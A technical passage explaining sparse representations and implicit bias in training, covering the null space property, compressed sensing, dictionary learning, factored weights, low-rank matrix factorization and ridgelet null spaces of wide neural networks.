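*From Sparse Solutions of Systems of Equations to Sparse Modeling of Signals* (Bruckstein, Donoho and Elad, 2009) explains a simple test for whether a signal's sparsest description is unique. The test uses the spark, the smallest number of atoms that are linearly dependent. If a description uses fewer than half that many atoms, every other description of the signal uses more. This is because the difference between any two descriptions of the same signal is in the dictionary's null space, so it has at least as many nonzero entries as the spark. The two descriptions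 together must have at least that many, so if one has fewer than half, the other has more than half. A dictionary with a duplicated atom has a spark of 2, so even a one-atom description fails the test. For n-dimensional atoms with random Gaussian entries, the spark is n + 1, and any description with up to n/2 atoms passes.

Uniqueness doesn't help much if nobody can find the description. Searching directly for the sparsest one is NP-hard, which means that no known method is fast in every case. Minimizing the l1 norm is a much easier problem, and the null space property is the exact condition under which it works. A dictionary has this property for s atoms if, for every nonzero list z in the null space and every choice of s positions,

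the sum of |zᵢ| at those positions < the sum of |zᵢ| at all the others.

Suppose a description c has at most s nonzero entries. Any other description of the same signal is c + z, where z is a nonzero vector in the null space. Adding z lowers the l1 norm by at most the sum of |z_i| over the positions c uses, and raises it by the sum of |z_i| over the other positions. The condition makes the second sum larger, so c has the smallest l1 norm. If the condition fails for some z and some set of s positions, take the description that keeps only the entries of z at those positions. The remaining entries of z, with their signs reversed, build the same signal with an l1 norm that is no larger, so basis pursuit can miss the s-atom description. In the (0.4, 0.4) example, the null space contains (0.4, 0.4, −1). The condition fails for s = 1 because the third entry has absolute value 1, while the other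 two sum to 0.8.

The null space property is hard to check in a large dictionary. Mutual coherence is easier. It is the largest absolute inner product between two different atoms, after scaling each to length 1. If μ is the coherence, basis pursuit recovers every description with s atoms when

s < (1 + 1/μ)/2.

This follows from the null space property. If z is in the null space, then zⱼ times atom j cancels the weighted sum of the other atoms. Taking the inner product with atom j gives |zⱼ| ≤ μ(‖z‖₁ − |zⱼ|), where ‖z‖₁ is the l1 norm, so no entry's magnitude can exceed μ/(1 + μ) times ‖z‖₁. If s satisfies the bound, the magnitudes of any s entries therefore add up to less than half of ‖z‖₁. The first three atoms have a coherence of 0.707, so the bound is s < 1.207, which guarantees the one-atom description of (1, 1).

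The coherence bound is conservative. If we merge two bases of n perpendicular unit vectors, the coherence is at least 1/√n, and the pair made of single-point spikes and Fourier waves reaches this minimum. With n = 1,024, that dictionary has 2,048 atoms, and the bound guarantees recovery of signals built from up to 16 of them. Recovery may still succeed with more atoms, but this argument no longer rules out a null-space vector concentrated on a few atoms.

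### Recovering a signal from few measurements

In the examples so far, the whole signal was known and the choice was among descriptions of it. With incomplete data, the choice of coefficients also determines the signal, just as the choice of fit to a few training examples determines predictions at other inputs. Compressed sensing deals with this case. David Donoho, and separately Emmanuel Candès, Justin Romberg and Terence Tao, established the main results in work published in 2006.

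Suppose there are p unknown coefficients, at most s of them nonzero, and n linear measurements, with n much smaller than p. Let D now be the n × p matrix that turns the coefficients into measurements. It has the restricted isometry property of order s, with constant δ, if

(1 − δ)‖c‖² ≤ ‖Dc‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖c‖²

for every list c with at most s nonzero entries. No positive lower bound could hold for all lists, because those in the null space give zero measurements. The property keeps sparse lists away from the null space.

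The difference between two s-sparse lists has at most 2s nonzero entries, so if the property holds at order 2s with δ below 1, two different s-sparse lists cannot give the same measurements. If δ is below √2 − 1, about 0.41, minimizing the l1 norm recovers every s-sparse list exactly from noiseless measurements, and small measurement errors cause proportionately small errors in the coefficients. If the lower bound fails, a sparse change to the coefficients may leave the measurements unchanged, or change them so little that noise hides the difference.

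For the Fourier aliases of the previous section, no δ below 1 works, because a weight of 1 on the constant and −1 on one of its aliases gives zero at every training point. The l1 rule does not distinguish the constant from its aliases either, although it does not require an equal split of the weight among them. Sampling at random points breaks these ties, because the waves then take different values at those points.

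With random Gaussian measurements, a number of order s log(p/s) is enough to recover every s-sparse list of p entries with high probability (texts that use n for the number of unknowns write this as s log(n/s)). The logarithm comes from counting the possible positions of the nonzero entries. There are at most (ep/s)ˢ ways to choose s positions out of p, and the logarithm of that is s log(ep/s). For any one choice, the probability that random measurements badly distort the lists on those positions falls exponentially with the number of measurements n, so making n a modest multiple of that logarithm is enough to cover all the choices at once. For 100 nonzero coefficients among a million, s log(p/s) is about 920 with natural logarithms, and a couple of thousand measurements can be enough to recover the full list.

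Smallest-l2 recovery does not succeed here because, as in the Fourier example, it typically keeps only about n/p of each true coefficient. But the l1 guarantee depends on the true coefficients being sparse in the given coordinates. If all million coefficients are of similar size, a couple of thousand measurements cannot determine them, and the l1 rule will still return at most a couple of thousand nonzero entries.

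### Learning with too many atoms

Sparse coding learns the dictionary as well as the coefficients, which adds another kind of redundancy. For any invertible matrix M, the dictionary DM with coefficients M⁻¹c builds the same signal as D with c. Sparsity rules out most of these alternatives, because M⁻¹c is usually dense when c is sparse. A dictionary is identifiable if the data determine its atoms up to their order and signs, once their lengths are fixed. This requires sufficiently varied data, because no number of samples can separate two atoms that always appear together in the same proportion.

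The l2 norm cannot identify the atoms in this way, because the smallest squared norm for a signal depends on the dictionary only through the frame operator. Any two dictionaries with the same frame operator therefore give the same minimum for every signal. Similarly, Lewicki and Olshausen point out that a probabilistic model with Gaussian coefficients and noise can describe only the variances and covariances of the pixels, and many different sets of atoms give the same ones.

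Even an identifiable dictionary may be hard to find, because the training objective has many local minima. Sulam, You and Zhu (2022), in *Recovery and Generalization in Over-Realized Dictionary Learning*, tested whether training with more atoms than the true dictionary contains would help. They generated data from 70 random atoms in 50 dimensions, with three atoms in each sample, and trained dictionaries of 70 to 500 atoms on 300 samples. They measured recovery error as the squared distance from each true atom to the nearest learned atom, ignoring sign, averaged over the true atoms.

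Up to a point, dictionaries with more than 70 atoms had lower training and test errors and came closer to the true atoms. With too many atoms for the number of samples, they overfitted and recovered the true atoms less accurately. More data raised the number of atoms at which this began.

A larger dictionary has more chances to contain something near each true atom, so Sulam and colleagues reduced the learned dictionaries to the original size. In a run with 90 atoms and 500 samples, the learned atoms fell into two clear groups, one very close to true atoms and the other far from all of them. The close ones appeared much more often in the representations of the training samples, and keeping only the 70 most-used atoms preserved most of the advantage. In a wider set of experiments, with 1.4 atoms and 0.06 active atoms per dimension, the recovery error was about 0.08 with ordinary training and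 about 0.004 when they trained with extra atoms and then pruned. In the hardest case, with 2 atoms and 0.16 active atoms per dimension, the error barely changed, from 0.74 to 0.72.

A learner with the original number of atoms could represent the true dictionary, which fits the noiseless data perfectly, so a lack of expressivity cannot explain its poor results. The extra atoms changed which solution training reached. Sulam and colleagues prove that, under suitable conditions, a low error on new data, measured with one atom per sample, implies good recovery, but this does not explain why larger dictionaries reach a low error more easily. One possible reason is that with more random starting atoms, some are more likely to begin near true ones. But when the researchers retrained using only the starting values of the atoms that survived pruning, the results were worse, so the other atoms apparently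 helped during training as well. The advantage of larger dictionaries shrank gradually as the researchers added noise to the samples.

### The cost of fitting noise sparsely

Preferring few features helps when the signal is sparse, but it hurts when a model must fit noisy labels exactly. In the Fourier example from Muthukumar and colleagues, the smallest-l2 rule lost signal to aliases. They describe the opposite weakness in rules that select few features, which overfit noise.

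Suppose there are n training examples, p independent Gaussian features of variance 1, and labels y that are pure noise with variance σ². The best prediction is zero, so a fit w has squared error ‖w‖² relative to that prediction. As with the Fourier features, the fit with the smallest l2 norm has an error of about σ²n/p when p is much larger than n.

For the smallest-l1 fit, the inner product of a feature's training values with y is at most about ‖y‖√(2 ln p) for all p features. Since the fit rebuilds y exactly, ‖y‖² is a sum of these inner products weighted by w, and therefore

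‖w‖₁ ≥ ‖y‖/√(2 ln p) ≈ σ√n/√(2 ln p).

The fit has at most n nonzero weights. For n numbers with a given l1 norm, the sum of squares is smallest when all have equal magnitude, so ‖w‖² is at least ‖w‖₁²/n, or about σ²/(2 ln p).

With 500 examples and 11 million features, the smallest-l2 solution has an error of about 0.000045σ², while the smallest-l1 solution has an error of at least about 0.03σ², nearly 700 times as much. Doubling the number of features halves the l2 error, but halving the lower bound on the l1 error requires squaring the number of features. The actual l1 error is of order σ²/ln(p/n), so it also falls only logarithmically.

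If the labels also contain a sparse signal, the smallest-l1 fit can do better than the smallest-l2 fit, which loses nearly all of the signal when p is this large. Much of the l1 rule's difficulty comes from fitting the labels exactly. Chen and colleagues handle noisy data by minimizing a combination of squared error and l1 norm, which leaves some of the noise unfitted.

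## What gradient training does with factored weights

Gradient descent from zero on ordinary weights converges to the fit with the smallest l2 norm, so finding the sparse solutions in the last section required separate algorithms. Gradient descent can find much the same solutions if the weights are factored, meaning that each weight is a product of two or more trainable numbers, like w = uv in the first section.

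We can compare the methods on the two-weight example from the last section, with its features swapped. The input is (1, 2) and the label is 2, so a fit requires w₁ + 2w₂ = 2. Direct training from zero ends at (0.4, 0.8), the fit with the smallest l2 norm. The fit with the smallest l1 norm is (0, 1).

### Weight decay on the factors

One way to get sparsity is to penalize the squares of the factors. For any u and v,

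½(u² + v²) = |uv| + ½(|u| − |v|)².

The last term is zero when |u| = |v|, so the smallest possible penalty for a given product w is |w|. Balancing the factors lowers the penalty without changing the function, so the factors are balanced at any minimum of the penalized loss. Weight decay on the factors is therefore an l1 penalty on the weights.

When a weight w is the product of D factors, the average of their squares is at least |w|^(2/D), by the inequality between arithmetic and geometric means. Kolb, Weber and colleagues (2025) prove in *Deep Weight Factorization* that, for any network, training the factors with weight decay has the same global and local minima as training the original weights with a penalty on the sum of |w|^(2/D).

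For D above 2, minimizing this penalty can give a sparser solution than minimizing the l1 norm. In the last section, the smallest-l1 description of the signal (0.4, 0.4) used two atoms with coefficients of 0.4 each, although a single atom with a coefficient of 1 was enough. With three factors per coefficient, the penalty is about 1.09 (2 × 0.4^(2/3)) for the two atoms and 1 for the single atom, so minimizing it selects the single atom instead.

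The drawback is extra local minima. In the two-weight problem, the l1 norm falls steadily along the line of fits from (2, 0) to (0, 1). The three-factor penalty is 1.59 at (2, 0) and rises to 1.71 before falling to 1 at (0, 1). Training that comes near (2, 0) can therefore get stuck there.

Ziyin and Wang (2023) applied the two-factor version to arbitrary networks in a method called spred. Its advantage over a direct l1 penalty is that u² + v² is smooth, whereas |w| has a kink at zero. Kolb and colleagues explain that stochastic gradient descent on |w| tends to oscillate around this kink instead of settling at zero. They trained a small network on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, and compared how many weights each method left at 80% accuracy. A direct l1 penalty followed by removal of the smallest weights left twice as many as the two-factor network and three times as many as the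 three-factor one.

They also compared factored networks with pruning methods, which remove weights from an ordinary network. The table gives the compression ratio (the original number of weights divided by the number left) for the sparsest network whose accuracy was within ten percentage points of the uncompressed network's.

| Network and data | Two factors | Three factors | Four factors | Best pruning method |
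|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-300-100, Fashion-MNIST | 362 | 1,422 | 1,442 | 302 |
| LeNet-5, Kuzushiji-MNIST | 78 | 134 | 139 | 37 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR10 | 1,169 | 1,456 | 1,161 | 721 |
| VGG-19, CIFAR100 | 939 | 1,014 | 675 | 218 |
| ResNet-18, Tiny ImageNet | 99 | 161 | 113 | 133 |

More factors did not always help. On Tiny ImageNet, the highest compression ratio that kept accuracy within five points of the uncompressed model's was 60 with two factors but only 13 with four.

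The theorem matches the minima of the two problems, but training still has to reach them. Standard starting values consistently failed with more than two factors, partly because a product of several small random numbers usually starts very close to zero and then hardly changes. The learning rate, or step size, also mattered. With a low rate, a four-factor network generalized as well as one that was 99.4% sparse, but did not become sparse itself.

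### Sparsity from the training path

Factored weights can lead to sparse solutions even without a penalty. Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2020), in *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models*, worked out how this happens under gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent as the step size goes to zero. They write each weight as w = a² − b², with a and b both starting at α, so w starts at zero. This is the product uv in other coordinates, with a = (u + v)/2 and b = (u − v)/2.

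Let g be the slope of the loss with respect to w. By the chain rule, a changes at the rate −2ag and b at the rate 2bg. Each number changes in proportion to its own size, so the solutions are exponentials:

a = αe^(−2G), b = αe^(2G),

where G is the integral of g over the training time so far. Subtracting the squares gives

w = α²(e^(−4G) − e^(4G)) = 2α² sinh(−4G),

and therefore arcsinh(w/2α²) = −4G.

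In a linear model, the slopes g are always a weighted sum of the training feature vectors, and so are their integrals over training time. Direct training from zero therefore gives weights w that are such a sum. With factored training, the transformed weights arcsinh(w/2α²) are such a sum instead. Training in which gradient flow acts on a transformed copy of the weights is called mirror flow.

The transformation determines which fit training reaches. Let Q, known as the potential, be the function whose slope at w is arcsinh(w/2α²). At the fit that minimizes the sum of Q over the weights, the slopes of Q have no component in the null space of the data, since otherwise moving within the set of fits would lower the sum. Slopes that form a weighted sum of training feature vectors meet this condition, and because Q is convex, only one fit meets it. If gradient flow reaches an exact fit, it reaches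 this one. For direct training, the same argument with ½w² in place of Q gives the fit with the smallest l2 norm.

The shape of Q depends on the starting scale α. If the weights stay much smaller than α², the slope of Q, arcsinh(w/2α²), is almost proportional to w, so Q behaves like w² and training selects nearly the fit with the smallest l2 norm. If the weights grow much larger than α², the slope has magnitude close to ln(|w|/α²). With α = 10⁻⁶, it is 27.6 at a weight of 1 and 25.3 at a weight of 0.1. The magnitude is nearly the same for every sizeable weight, as it is for |w|, so the selected fit approaches the one with the smallest l1 norm.

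During training, the weight w changes at the rate −4g√(w² + 4α⁴), so a weight that has already grown changes faster for the same slope g than one still near zero. In the two-weight problem, the slope for w₂ is always twice the slope for w₁. Because growth is exponential, by the time w₁ has grown by a large factor F from its initial scale of α², w₂ has grown by F². So w₂ reaches 1 when F = 1/α, when w₁ is only about α. As α shrinks, the learned weights (w₁, w₂) approach (0, 1).

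### The same factors under two rules

With D factors, the weight becomes w = aᴰ − bᴰ. Woodworth and colleagues prove that as α goes to zero, gradient flow on squared error without a penalty approaches the smallest-l1 fit at every depth of two or more. They describe the result as surprising, and for three or more factors it differs from the |w|^(2/D) preference that weight decay produces. At those depths, the slope of the potential levels off at a constant as the weight grows, so the potential behaves like |w|.

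For the (0.4, 0.4) signal with three factors per coefficient, weight decay favours the single atom, while unpenalized training from a tiny start favours the two atoms. The factors, data and redundancy are the same in both cases, so the different answers must come from the selection rule. The loss function also matters. Woodworth and colleagues note that with the logistic loss, which is common in classification, unpenalized training again corresponds to the power 2/D.

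Direct training finds the fit nearest its starting point, but factored training generally does not. Woodworth and colleagues calculated which fit lies closest to the starting factors in parameter space. This fit matches the result of gradient flow when α is very large or very small, but for values in between, gradient flow and the nearest-fit rule minimize different functions. As α shrinks, the function for the nearest-fit rule also approaches the l1 norm much faster than the one for gradient flow.

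### How small the start must be

Let ε = αᴰ be the initial scale of the product. We can calculate the exact fit in the two-weight problem from the potential, and the table shows how much weight remains on w₁. The smallest-l1 fit puts no weight on w₁, while direct training leaves 0.4.

| ε | w₁ with two factors | w₁ with three factors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.394 | 0.387 |
| 0.01 | 0.097 | 0.041 |
| 0.0001 | 0.010 | 0.00067 |
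| 0.000001 | 0.0010 | 0.0000075 |

*Linear regression with overparameterized linear neural networks* (Matt and Stöger, 2025) proves tight bounds on this error for any linear problem with a unique smallest-l1 fit. The error shrinks in proportion to ε with three or more factors and as ε^(1−ϱ) with two, where ϱ depends on the data and 0 ≤ ϱ < 1.

Some changes to the weights leave the training predictions the same. Such a change may reduce the l1 norm of the weights that the smallest-l1 fit uses, but it must add weight elsewhere, and ϱ is the largest possible ratio of the reduction to the addition. In the two-weight problem, lowering w₂ by 1 requires raising w₁ by 2, so ϱ = 1/2 and the error shrinks as √ε. If ϱ were 1, different fits would tie for the smallest l1 norm. The ratio is closely related to the null space property, which determines when basis pursuit succeeds.

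Woodworth and colleagues found that α may need to be exponentially small for the two-factor potential to match the l1 norm. Their requirement covers all directions of the weights at once, whereas Matt and Stöger's rate applies to one fixed problem. The two results are consistent because convergence is extremely slow for a problem with ϱ close to 1.

Label noise tends to create such problems. Matt and Stöger simulated 60 measurements of 300 unknowns, five of them nonzero. Without noise, the smallest-l1 fit recovered the five nonzero values, and the errors shrank at the predicted rates. With noise, the smallest-l1 fit had many more nonzero weights, ϱ rose close to 1, and two-factor training approached that fit slowly. At a noise level of 3%, two-factor training recovered the signal less accurately than the smallest-l1 fit even with ε = 10⁻⁷, but training with three or more factors was as accurate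 as that fit from larger starts.

Starting with very small factors also slows training, because the loss is flat where all the factors are zero. With two factors, the time to leave this region grows only with the logarithm of 1/α. With three, it grows in proportion to 1/α, because each factor changes at a rate proportional to its square.

The starting scale affects nonlinear networks as well. Woodworth and colleagues took a network with one hidden layer of 5,000 ReLUs, multiplied its usual starting weights by various constants, and trained each version to 100% training accuracy on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. Test error was about 1.4% for multipliers up to 2 and about 2.4% for multipliers of 50 or more. Training only the output layer, which leaves the features fixed, gave 2.7%. The starting scale therefore influenced which of many perfect fits training reached, although the experiment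 does not establish that the better networks had a smaller l1 norm in any particular representation.

### Finite steps and noisy gradients

Practical training takes finite steps and usually relies on stochastic gradient descent. Bartolomaeus and Rauhut (2026), in *Implicit Bias of (Stochastic) Gradient Descent on Deep Linear Diagonal Networks*, extend the theory to this case for any number of factors. They prove that if the steps are small enough, gradient descent ends exactly where gradient flow would end from slightly different starting values. The correction to the starting values is at most proportional to the largest step size. For stochastic gradient descent, they prove the result for nonnegative weights of the form w = aᴰ.

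Matt and Stöger cite results in which several changes to training act like a smaller ε and so strengthen the preference for a small l1 norm. These changes include noise during training (Pesme et al., 2021), large steps combined with stochastic gradients, and weight normalization, which trains the length and direction of a weight vector separately.

Bartolomaeus and Rauhut are more cautious about the correction in their theorem, concluding that it does not directly promote sparsity. The correction is largest for the weights that move most during training, which are usually the ones that end up nonzero, and it increases the penalty on those weights.

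In the two-weight problem, lowering the average starting scale can either lower or raise the final value of w₁, depending on whether both starts shrink together. With two factors and α = 0.001, w₁ ends at about 0.001. Halving the effective start of both weights would halve this value. Halving only the start of w₂, the useful weight, would double it to 0.002, because w₂ would take longer to reach 1 and w₁ would keep growing in the meantime.

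### Copies and one-to-one reparameterizations

Factored training also responds differently to duplicated features than direct training does. If a feature has k copies, each with its own pair of factors, the copies receive identical updates and their weights sum to 2kα² sinh(−4G). Together they act like one weight with α² replaced by kα². In the two-weight problem from the last section, nine copies of the first feature raise w₁ from 0.4 to 1.38 under direct training. With two factors and α = 0.001, they raise it only from about 0.001 to 0.009, and w₁ still goes to zero as α does.

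Woodworth and colleagues prove a more general version of this, in which the weights can have different starting scales. These differences don't affect the penalty in the l1 limit, but they do in the l2-like limit, where the penalty on each squared weight is inversely proportional to the square of its starting scale.

The redundancy inside each product matters less than one might think. Chou, Maly and Stöger (2023), in *How to induce regularization in linear models*, study the parameterization

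w = sign(z)|z|^(2/p),

which gives each weight exactly one setting of z. They prove that for p between 1 and 2, gradient flow from a small start approaches the fit with the smallest lp norm, which uses the sum of |w|ᵖ. One of their examples is −0.7w₁ + w₂ = 2. The smallest-lp fit is about (−0.30, 1.79) for p = 1.2 and (−0.88, 1.38) for p = 1.8, and gradient descent approached the right one in each case. When they changed the loss function, training took a different amount of time but ended in the same place.

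A penalty can also produce sparsity without redundant parameters. If w = z|z|, then z² = |w|, so weight decay on the single parameter z is an l1 penalty on w. In both cases, the preference for sparsity comes from the nonlinear relation between the parameter and the weight. A small change in z barely changes w near zero but changes it much more farther out.

The second factor does have a practical use. With w = z|z|, the gradient with respect to z vanishes at zero, so a weight that starts there never moves. With w = uv, starting at u = 0.001 and v = 0 also makes the weight zero, but the gradient with respect to v is nonzero, so the weight can grow in either direction. The redundancy here makes sparse solutions easier to reach, but the preference for them comes from the product form.

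### From sparse weights to low-rank matrices

Network layers multiply matrices rather than single numbers. A matrix's singular values are the counterpart of a list of weights. They measure how strongly the matrix stretches its inputs along a set of perpendicular directions. The rank is the number of nonzero singular values, and the nuclear norm is their sum, so a small nuclear norm favours low rank just as a small l1 norm favours sparsity.

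If W = UV, the smallest possible value of half the sum of squared entries in U and V is the nuclear norm of W. Attention scores in a transformer depend on the product of a query matrix and a key matrix, so an explicit squared penalty on both matrices acts as a nuclear-norm penalty on their product.

*Implicit Regularization in Matrix Factorization* (Gunasekar et al., 2017) studied training without a penalty. The task was to fit a symmetric matrix of the form UUᵀ, where U is large enough to allow any rank, to too few measurements to determine the matrix. In experiments, gradient descent found fits with a low nuclear norm. This led to an influential conjecture that gradient descent reaches the smallest nuclear norm of any fit as the starting values and the step size go to zero.

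They proved this for measurement matrices that commute, meaning the order of multiplication does not matter. Such matrices share a set of perpendicular directions, and along each one the problem reduces to a single factored weight. *Implicit Regularization in Deep Matrix Factorization* (2019) extends the theorem from two factors to any number. As with single weights, the result depends on the loss function. *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2017) reports that with an exponential loss and some further assumptions, training from any starting point approaches a solution tied to the nuclear norm.

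Most practical measurements do not commute, including those in matrix completion, where each measurement reveals one entry of an unknown matrix. Woodworth and colleagues tested a 10 × 10 matrix of rank one with 60 visible entries, using factors with k columns and random starting entries of typical size α. When α²k was well below 1, training found a fit with nearly the same nuclear norm as the true matrix. When α²k was well above 1, training still fitted the visible entries, but the predictions for the hidden entries hardly moved from their starting values.

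### Low rank one step at a time

The training path suggests another explanation for low rank, which does not involve minimizing a norm. Suppose the target matrix is fully visible and has singular values 2, 1 and 0.5. To keep the directions separate, let the target be symmetric with no negative eigenvalues, and start both factors at 0.001 times the identity matrix. With half the squared error as the loss, a singular value w with target s then grows at the rate 2w(s − w). While w is small, this is exponential growth at a rate proportional to s, so the largest target comes first:

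| Training time | Target 2 | Target 1 | Target 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.99 | 0.02 | 0.0001 |
| 10 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 0.02 |
| 20 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

The matrix is close to rank one at time 5 and close to rank two at time 10. Under direct training, all three values would cover the same fraction of the distance to their targets at every moment. With incomplete data, training may fit all the observed data before the later directions have grown. *Towards Resolving the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Matrix Factorization* (2020) calls this greedy low-rank learning. Bartolomaeus and Rauhut saw a similar pattern with sparse weights, where the loss fell in sudden drops.

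Low rank and a small norm often go together, but Razin and Cohen argued in 2020 that a matrix can get closer to low rank as its norm grows. For example, a 2 × 2 matrix might have off-diagonal entries of 1, a bottom-right entry of 0 and an unobserved top-left entry x. Its nuclear norm is smallest at x = 0, where both singular values are 1. As x increases from 0, the nuclear norm grows, but the matrix gets closer to rank one. At x = 100, the singular values are about 100 and 0.01.

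If both factors start at the same small multiple of the identity, they remain transposes of each other throughout training because the data are symmetric. Their product then has the form UUᵀ, whose determinant cannot be negative, so the top-left entry times the bottom-right entry is always at least the square of the off-diagonal entry. As training brings the off-diagonal entry towards 1 and the bottom-right entry towards 0, the top-left entry must grow without limit. Every norm of the matrix grows with it, though only at about the cube root of the training time, while the matrix approaches rank one.

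Minimizing a norm cannot explain this, whichever norm is chosen, because fits with a small norm exist and training moves away from them. The argument requires a positive determinant at the start of training, and it does not show how often low norm and low rank conflict in larger problems. *Bilinear Sequence Regression* (2024) compares gradient descent with nuclear norm minimization in one such problem, where a model learns from long sequences of high-dimensional vectors. Gradient descent from small initial weights did not end at the fit with the smallest nuclear norm. With slightly more examples than an ideal statistical method would need, gradient descent recovered the target and the smallest-nuclear-norm fit did not.

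## Wide layers as overcomplete families of neurons

The factored models in the last section still compute linear functions of their inputs. A network with a hidden layer of ReLUs does not, but its output is linear in its output weights. With N neurons it computes

f(x) = c₁σ(a₁·x − b₁) + … + c_N σ(a_N·x − b_N),

where σ is the activation function, such as the ReLU, and each neuron has incoming weights a, a threshold b and an output weight c. This is a weighted sum of atoms from a dictionary with one atom for every possible choice of a and b.

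A network of unlimited width could use the whole dictionary at once. If γ(a, b) is the weight on the neuron with those parameters, the sum becomes an integral:

S[γ](x) = ∫ γ(a, b) σ(a·x − b) da db.

S corresponds to synthesis in a frame, and it is linear in γ even though the network is not linear in a and b. The wide networks that compute f are the solutions γ of S[γ] = f, and any two solutions differ by an element of the null space of S.

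### The ridgelet transform

Murata, Candès and Rubin independently developed a formula for one such γ between 1996 and 1998. The ridgelet transform of f is

R[f](a, b) = ∫ f(x) ρ(a·x − b) dx,

where we can choose ρ, a function of one variable. Like the coefficients from a dual frame, these are inner products of f with a fixed family of functions. Applying S to them gives f multiplied by a number that depends on σ and ρ but not on f. If we choose ρ so that this number is 1, the network computes f.

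In *Ghosts in Neural Networks*, Sonoda, Ishikawa and Ikeda (2026) derive the formula by splitting σ into waves. A wave of frequency ω in a·x − b is a wave of frequency ωa in the input x. The part of the output with frequency ξ therefore comes from all neurons with a = ξ/ω for some ω. To get f, we can weight these neurons by f's component at ξ times any profile in ω, given by the function ρ, and then adjust the overall scale.

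Only one number has to have the right value, so infinitely many profiles are suitable, and each gives its own γ. For infinitely many other profiles, that number is zero. With any of these, the ridgelet transform of a nonzero f is a nonzero γ whose output is zero everywhere.

In a numerical test with tanh neurons, Sonoda and colleagues rebuilt a sine wave from two different profiles, with root-mean-square errors of about 0.0006 and 0.0007. Subtracting one set of weights from the other gave a nonzero γ whose output was about 0.001.

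### Every solution, and what remains at finite width

The paper began as a 2021 preprint, and the much longer version of July 2026 proves that ridgelets account for the whole null space. Every solution is the smallest-norm solution plus a null element, and its squared norm is the sum of the squared norms of those two parts, as it is for a frame.

Among all γ that S maps to f, the smallest squared norm is ‖f‖²/κ, where κ depends on the activation but not on f. This is the counterpart of a tight frame. Although the null space of S is infinite-dimensional, minimizing the norm of γ adds no preference among functions beyond the ordinary norm ‖f‖². The paper constructs the norm on γ so that S behaves well for activations that keep growing, such as the ReLU, and this norm differs from the one used in weight decay.

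Part of this null space comes from rescaling ReLU neurons, since γ can move weight between a neuron and its scaled copies without changing the function. Other null elements involve neurons with kinks in different places. Write [z]₊ for the ReLU's output when its input is z. Since [z]₊ − [−z]₊ = z, a neuron minus its mirror image is a straight line. Three such pairs, with kinks at 0, 1 and 2 and weights 1, −2 and 1, give

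x − 2(x − 1) + (x − 2) = 0.

The six neurons cancel exactly, although none of them is idle.

A network with a fixed list of distinct neurons may have no exact cancellations of this kind, but Sonoda and colleagues show that approximate ones always exist for a suitable choice of neurons. Given a null γ whose absolute weights add up to 1, we can draw N neurons with probabilities proportional to |γ| and give each a weight of 1/N with the sign of γ at that neuron. The output is an average of N independent random functions whose mean is zero, so its typical size is proportional to 1/√N. With 10,000 neurons, it is about 1% of the size of a typical neuron's output, while the absolute weights still add up to 1.

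The theorem's contribution is that the finite networks approximate a particular null element, with weights that converge to the chosen γ as N grows. The rate is unremarkable, because random signs on any collection of neurons would make the output shrink equally fast. Those signs would average out to zero, however, rather than converge to a chosen γ.

### Functions hidden in the null space

The null space is large enough to store other functions. Suppose a network computes f₀ with the smallest-norm γ. We can add to γ the ridgelet transform of another function f₁, using a profile for which the added term's output is zero. The network still computes f₀, but the same weights would compute f₁ with a different activation function τ. Sonoda and colleagues prove that a network can store an infinite sequence of functions in this way, each with its own τ, if the sum of their squared norms is finite.

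They also show that adding a perturbation δ to γ makes the network compute f₁ without changing the activation. The perturbation is the smallest-norm solution of S[δ] = f₁ − f₀, and adding it leaves the stored copy in place.

However, the same perturbation would turn f₀ into f₁ in a network with nothing stored, and storing f₁ does not make the perturbation smaller. Storage matters only because a fixed linear rule can compute the perturbation from the network's own weights, without being given f₁. The rule depends on choosing the right τ, because it computes what the weights would output under τ, subtracts the current output, and converts the difference into weights.

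Sonoda and colleagues note that an arbitrary perturbation may reveal nothing, and they leave open whether any learning algorithm produces a perturbation that reveals hidden functions. The theorem therefore does not establish that fine-tuning (further training of a trained network) would reveal them.

In the linear model, gradient descent on γ could not do so by itself. Its steps depend on γ only through the output, so two networks with the same output but different null-space content would receive the same updates to γ. Real networks also train a and b, and the update to a neuron's incoming weights is proportional to its output weight. A training step would therefore generally disturb the cancellation among the six neurons above. This means null-space content can affect training in real networks, but the argument does not determine how.

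### Fixed neurons and the l2 choice

If we fix the hidden neurons and train only the output weights, the network is a linear model, and gradient descent from zero finds the fit whose output weights have the smallest l2 norm. How smooth that fit is depends on which neurons are in the hidden layer.

In a model with one input, each neuron has the form [x − b]₊, with thresholds b spread evenly along the input axis. The model also includes a straight line that isn't penalized. The neuron at b changes the slope of the function by γ(b), so γ is the second derivative f″, and the squared l2 norm of γ is ∫f″(x)² dx. Among functions that pass through the data, the natural cubic spline, a smooth curve made of cubic pieces, minimizes this integral.

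With other neurons, the same rule has no preference for smoothness. Sonoda, Ishikawa and Ikeda (2021), in *Ridge Regression with Over-Parametrized Two-Layer Networks Converge to Ridgelet Spectrum*, study an l2 penalty on output weights when the incoming weights cover a wide range evenly. They use periodic activations, such as a ReLU that repeats after a long interval. As the width and then the number of examples grow, γ approaches the ridgelet transform of

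p(x)f(x) / (p(x) + β),

where p is the density of the training inputs and β is the strength of the penalty. The network learns f where inputs are common and something close to zero where they are rare. This function minimizes the squared error plus β‖f‖², so the cost is again the ordinary norm. Large incoming weights make steep neurons available, and sharp features then cost no more than gentle ones.

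In the kernel regime, a network starts from large weights and its neurons barely change. All the weights train, but the selection is still l2-type. The network behaves like a linear model whose features are the derivatives of the output with respect to each weight. For an output weight, this derivative is the neuron itself. For a threshold, it is a step at b multiplied by the neuron's output weight. If the output weights start small, the steps hardly matter, and with neurons like those in the spline example the fit is close to the cubic spline. Larger initial output weights allow the fit to bend more sharply at the training points.

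### Weight decay and the total change of slope

Weight decay on both layers leads to a different preference. Savarese, Evron and colleagues (2019), in *How do infinite width bounded norm networks look in function space?*, penalize the incoming and output weights but not the thresholds. Each neuron contributes ½(c² + ‖a‖²) to the penalty. As with the product uv in the last section, rescaling the neuron can reduce this to |c|‖a‖ without changing the function. Weight decay is therefore an l1 penalty on the neurons' strengths |c|‖a‖.

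With one input, a neuron's strength is the amount by which it changes the slope at its kink. Savarese and colleagues prove that the smallest penalty for a function f is

max( ∫ |f″(x)| dx, |f′(−∞) + f′(+∞)| ).

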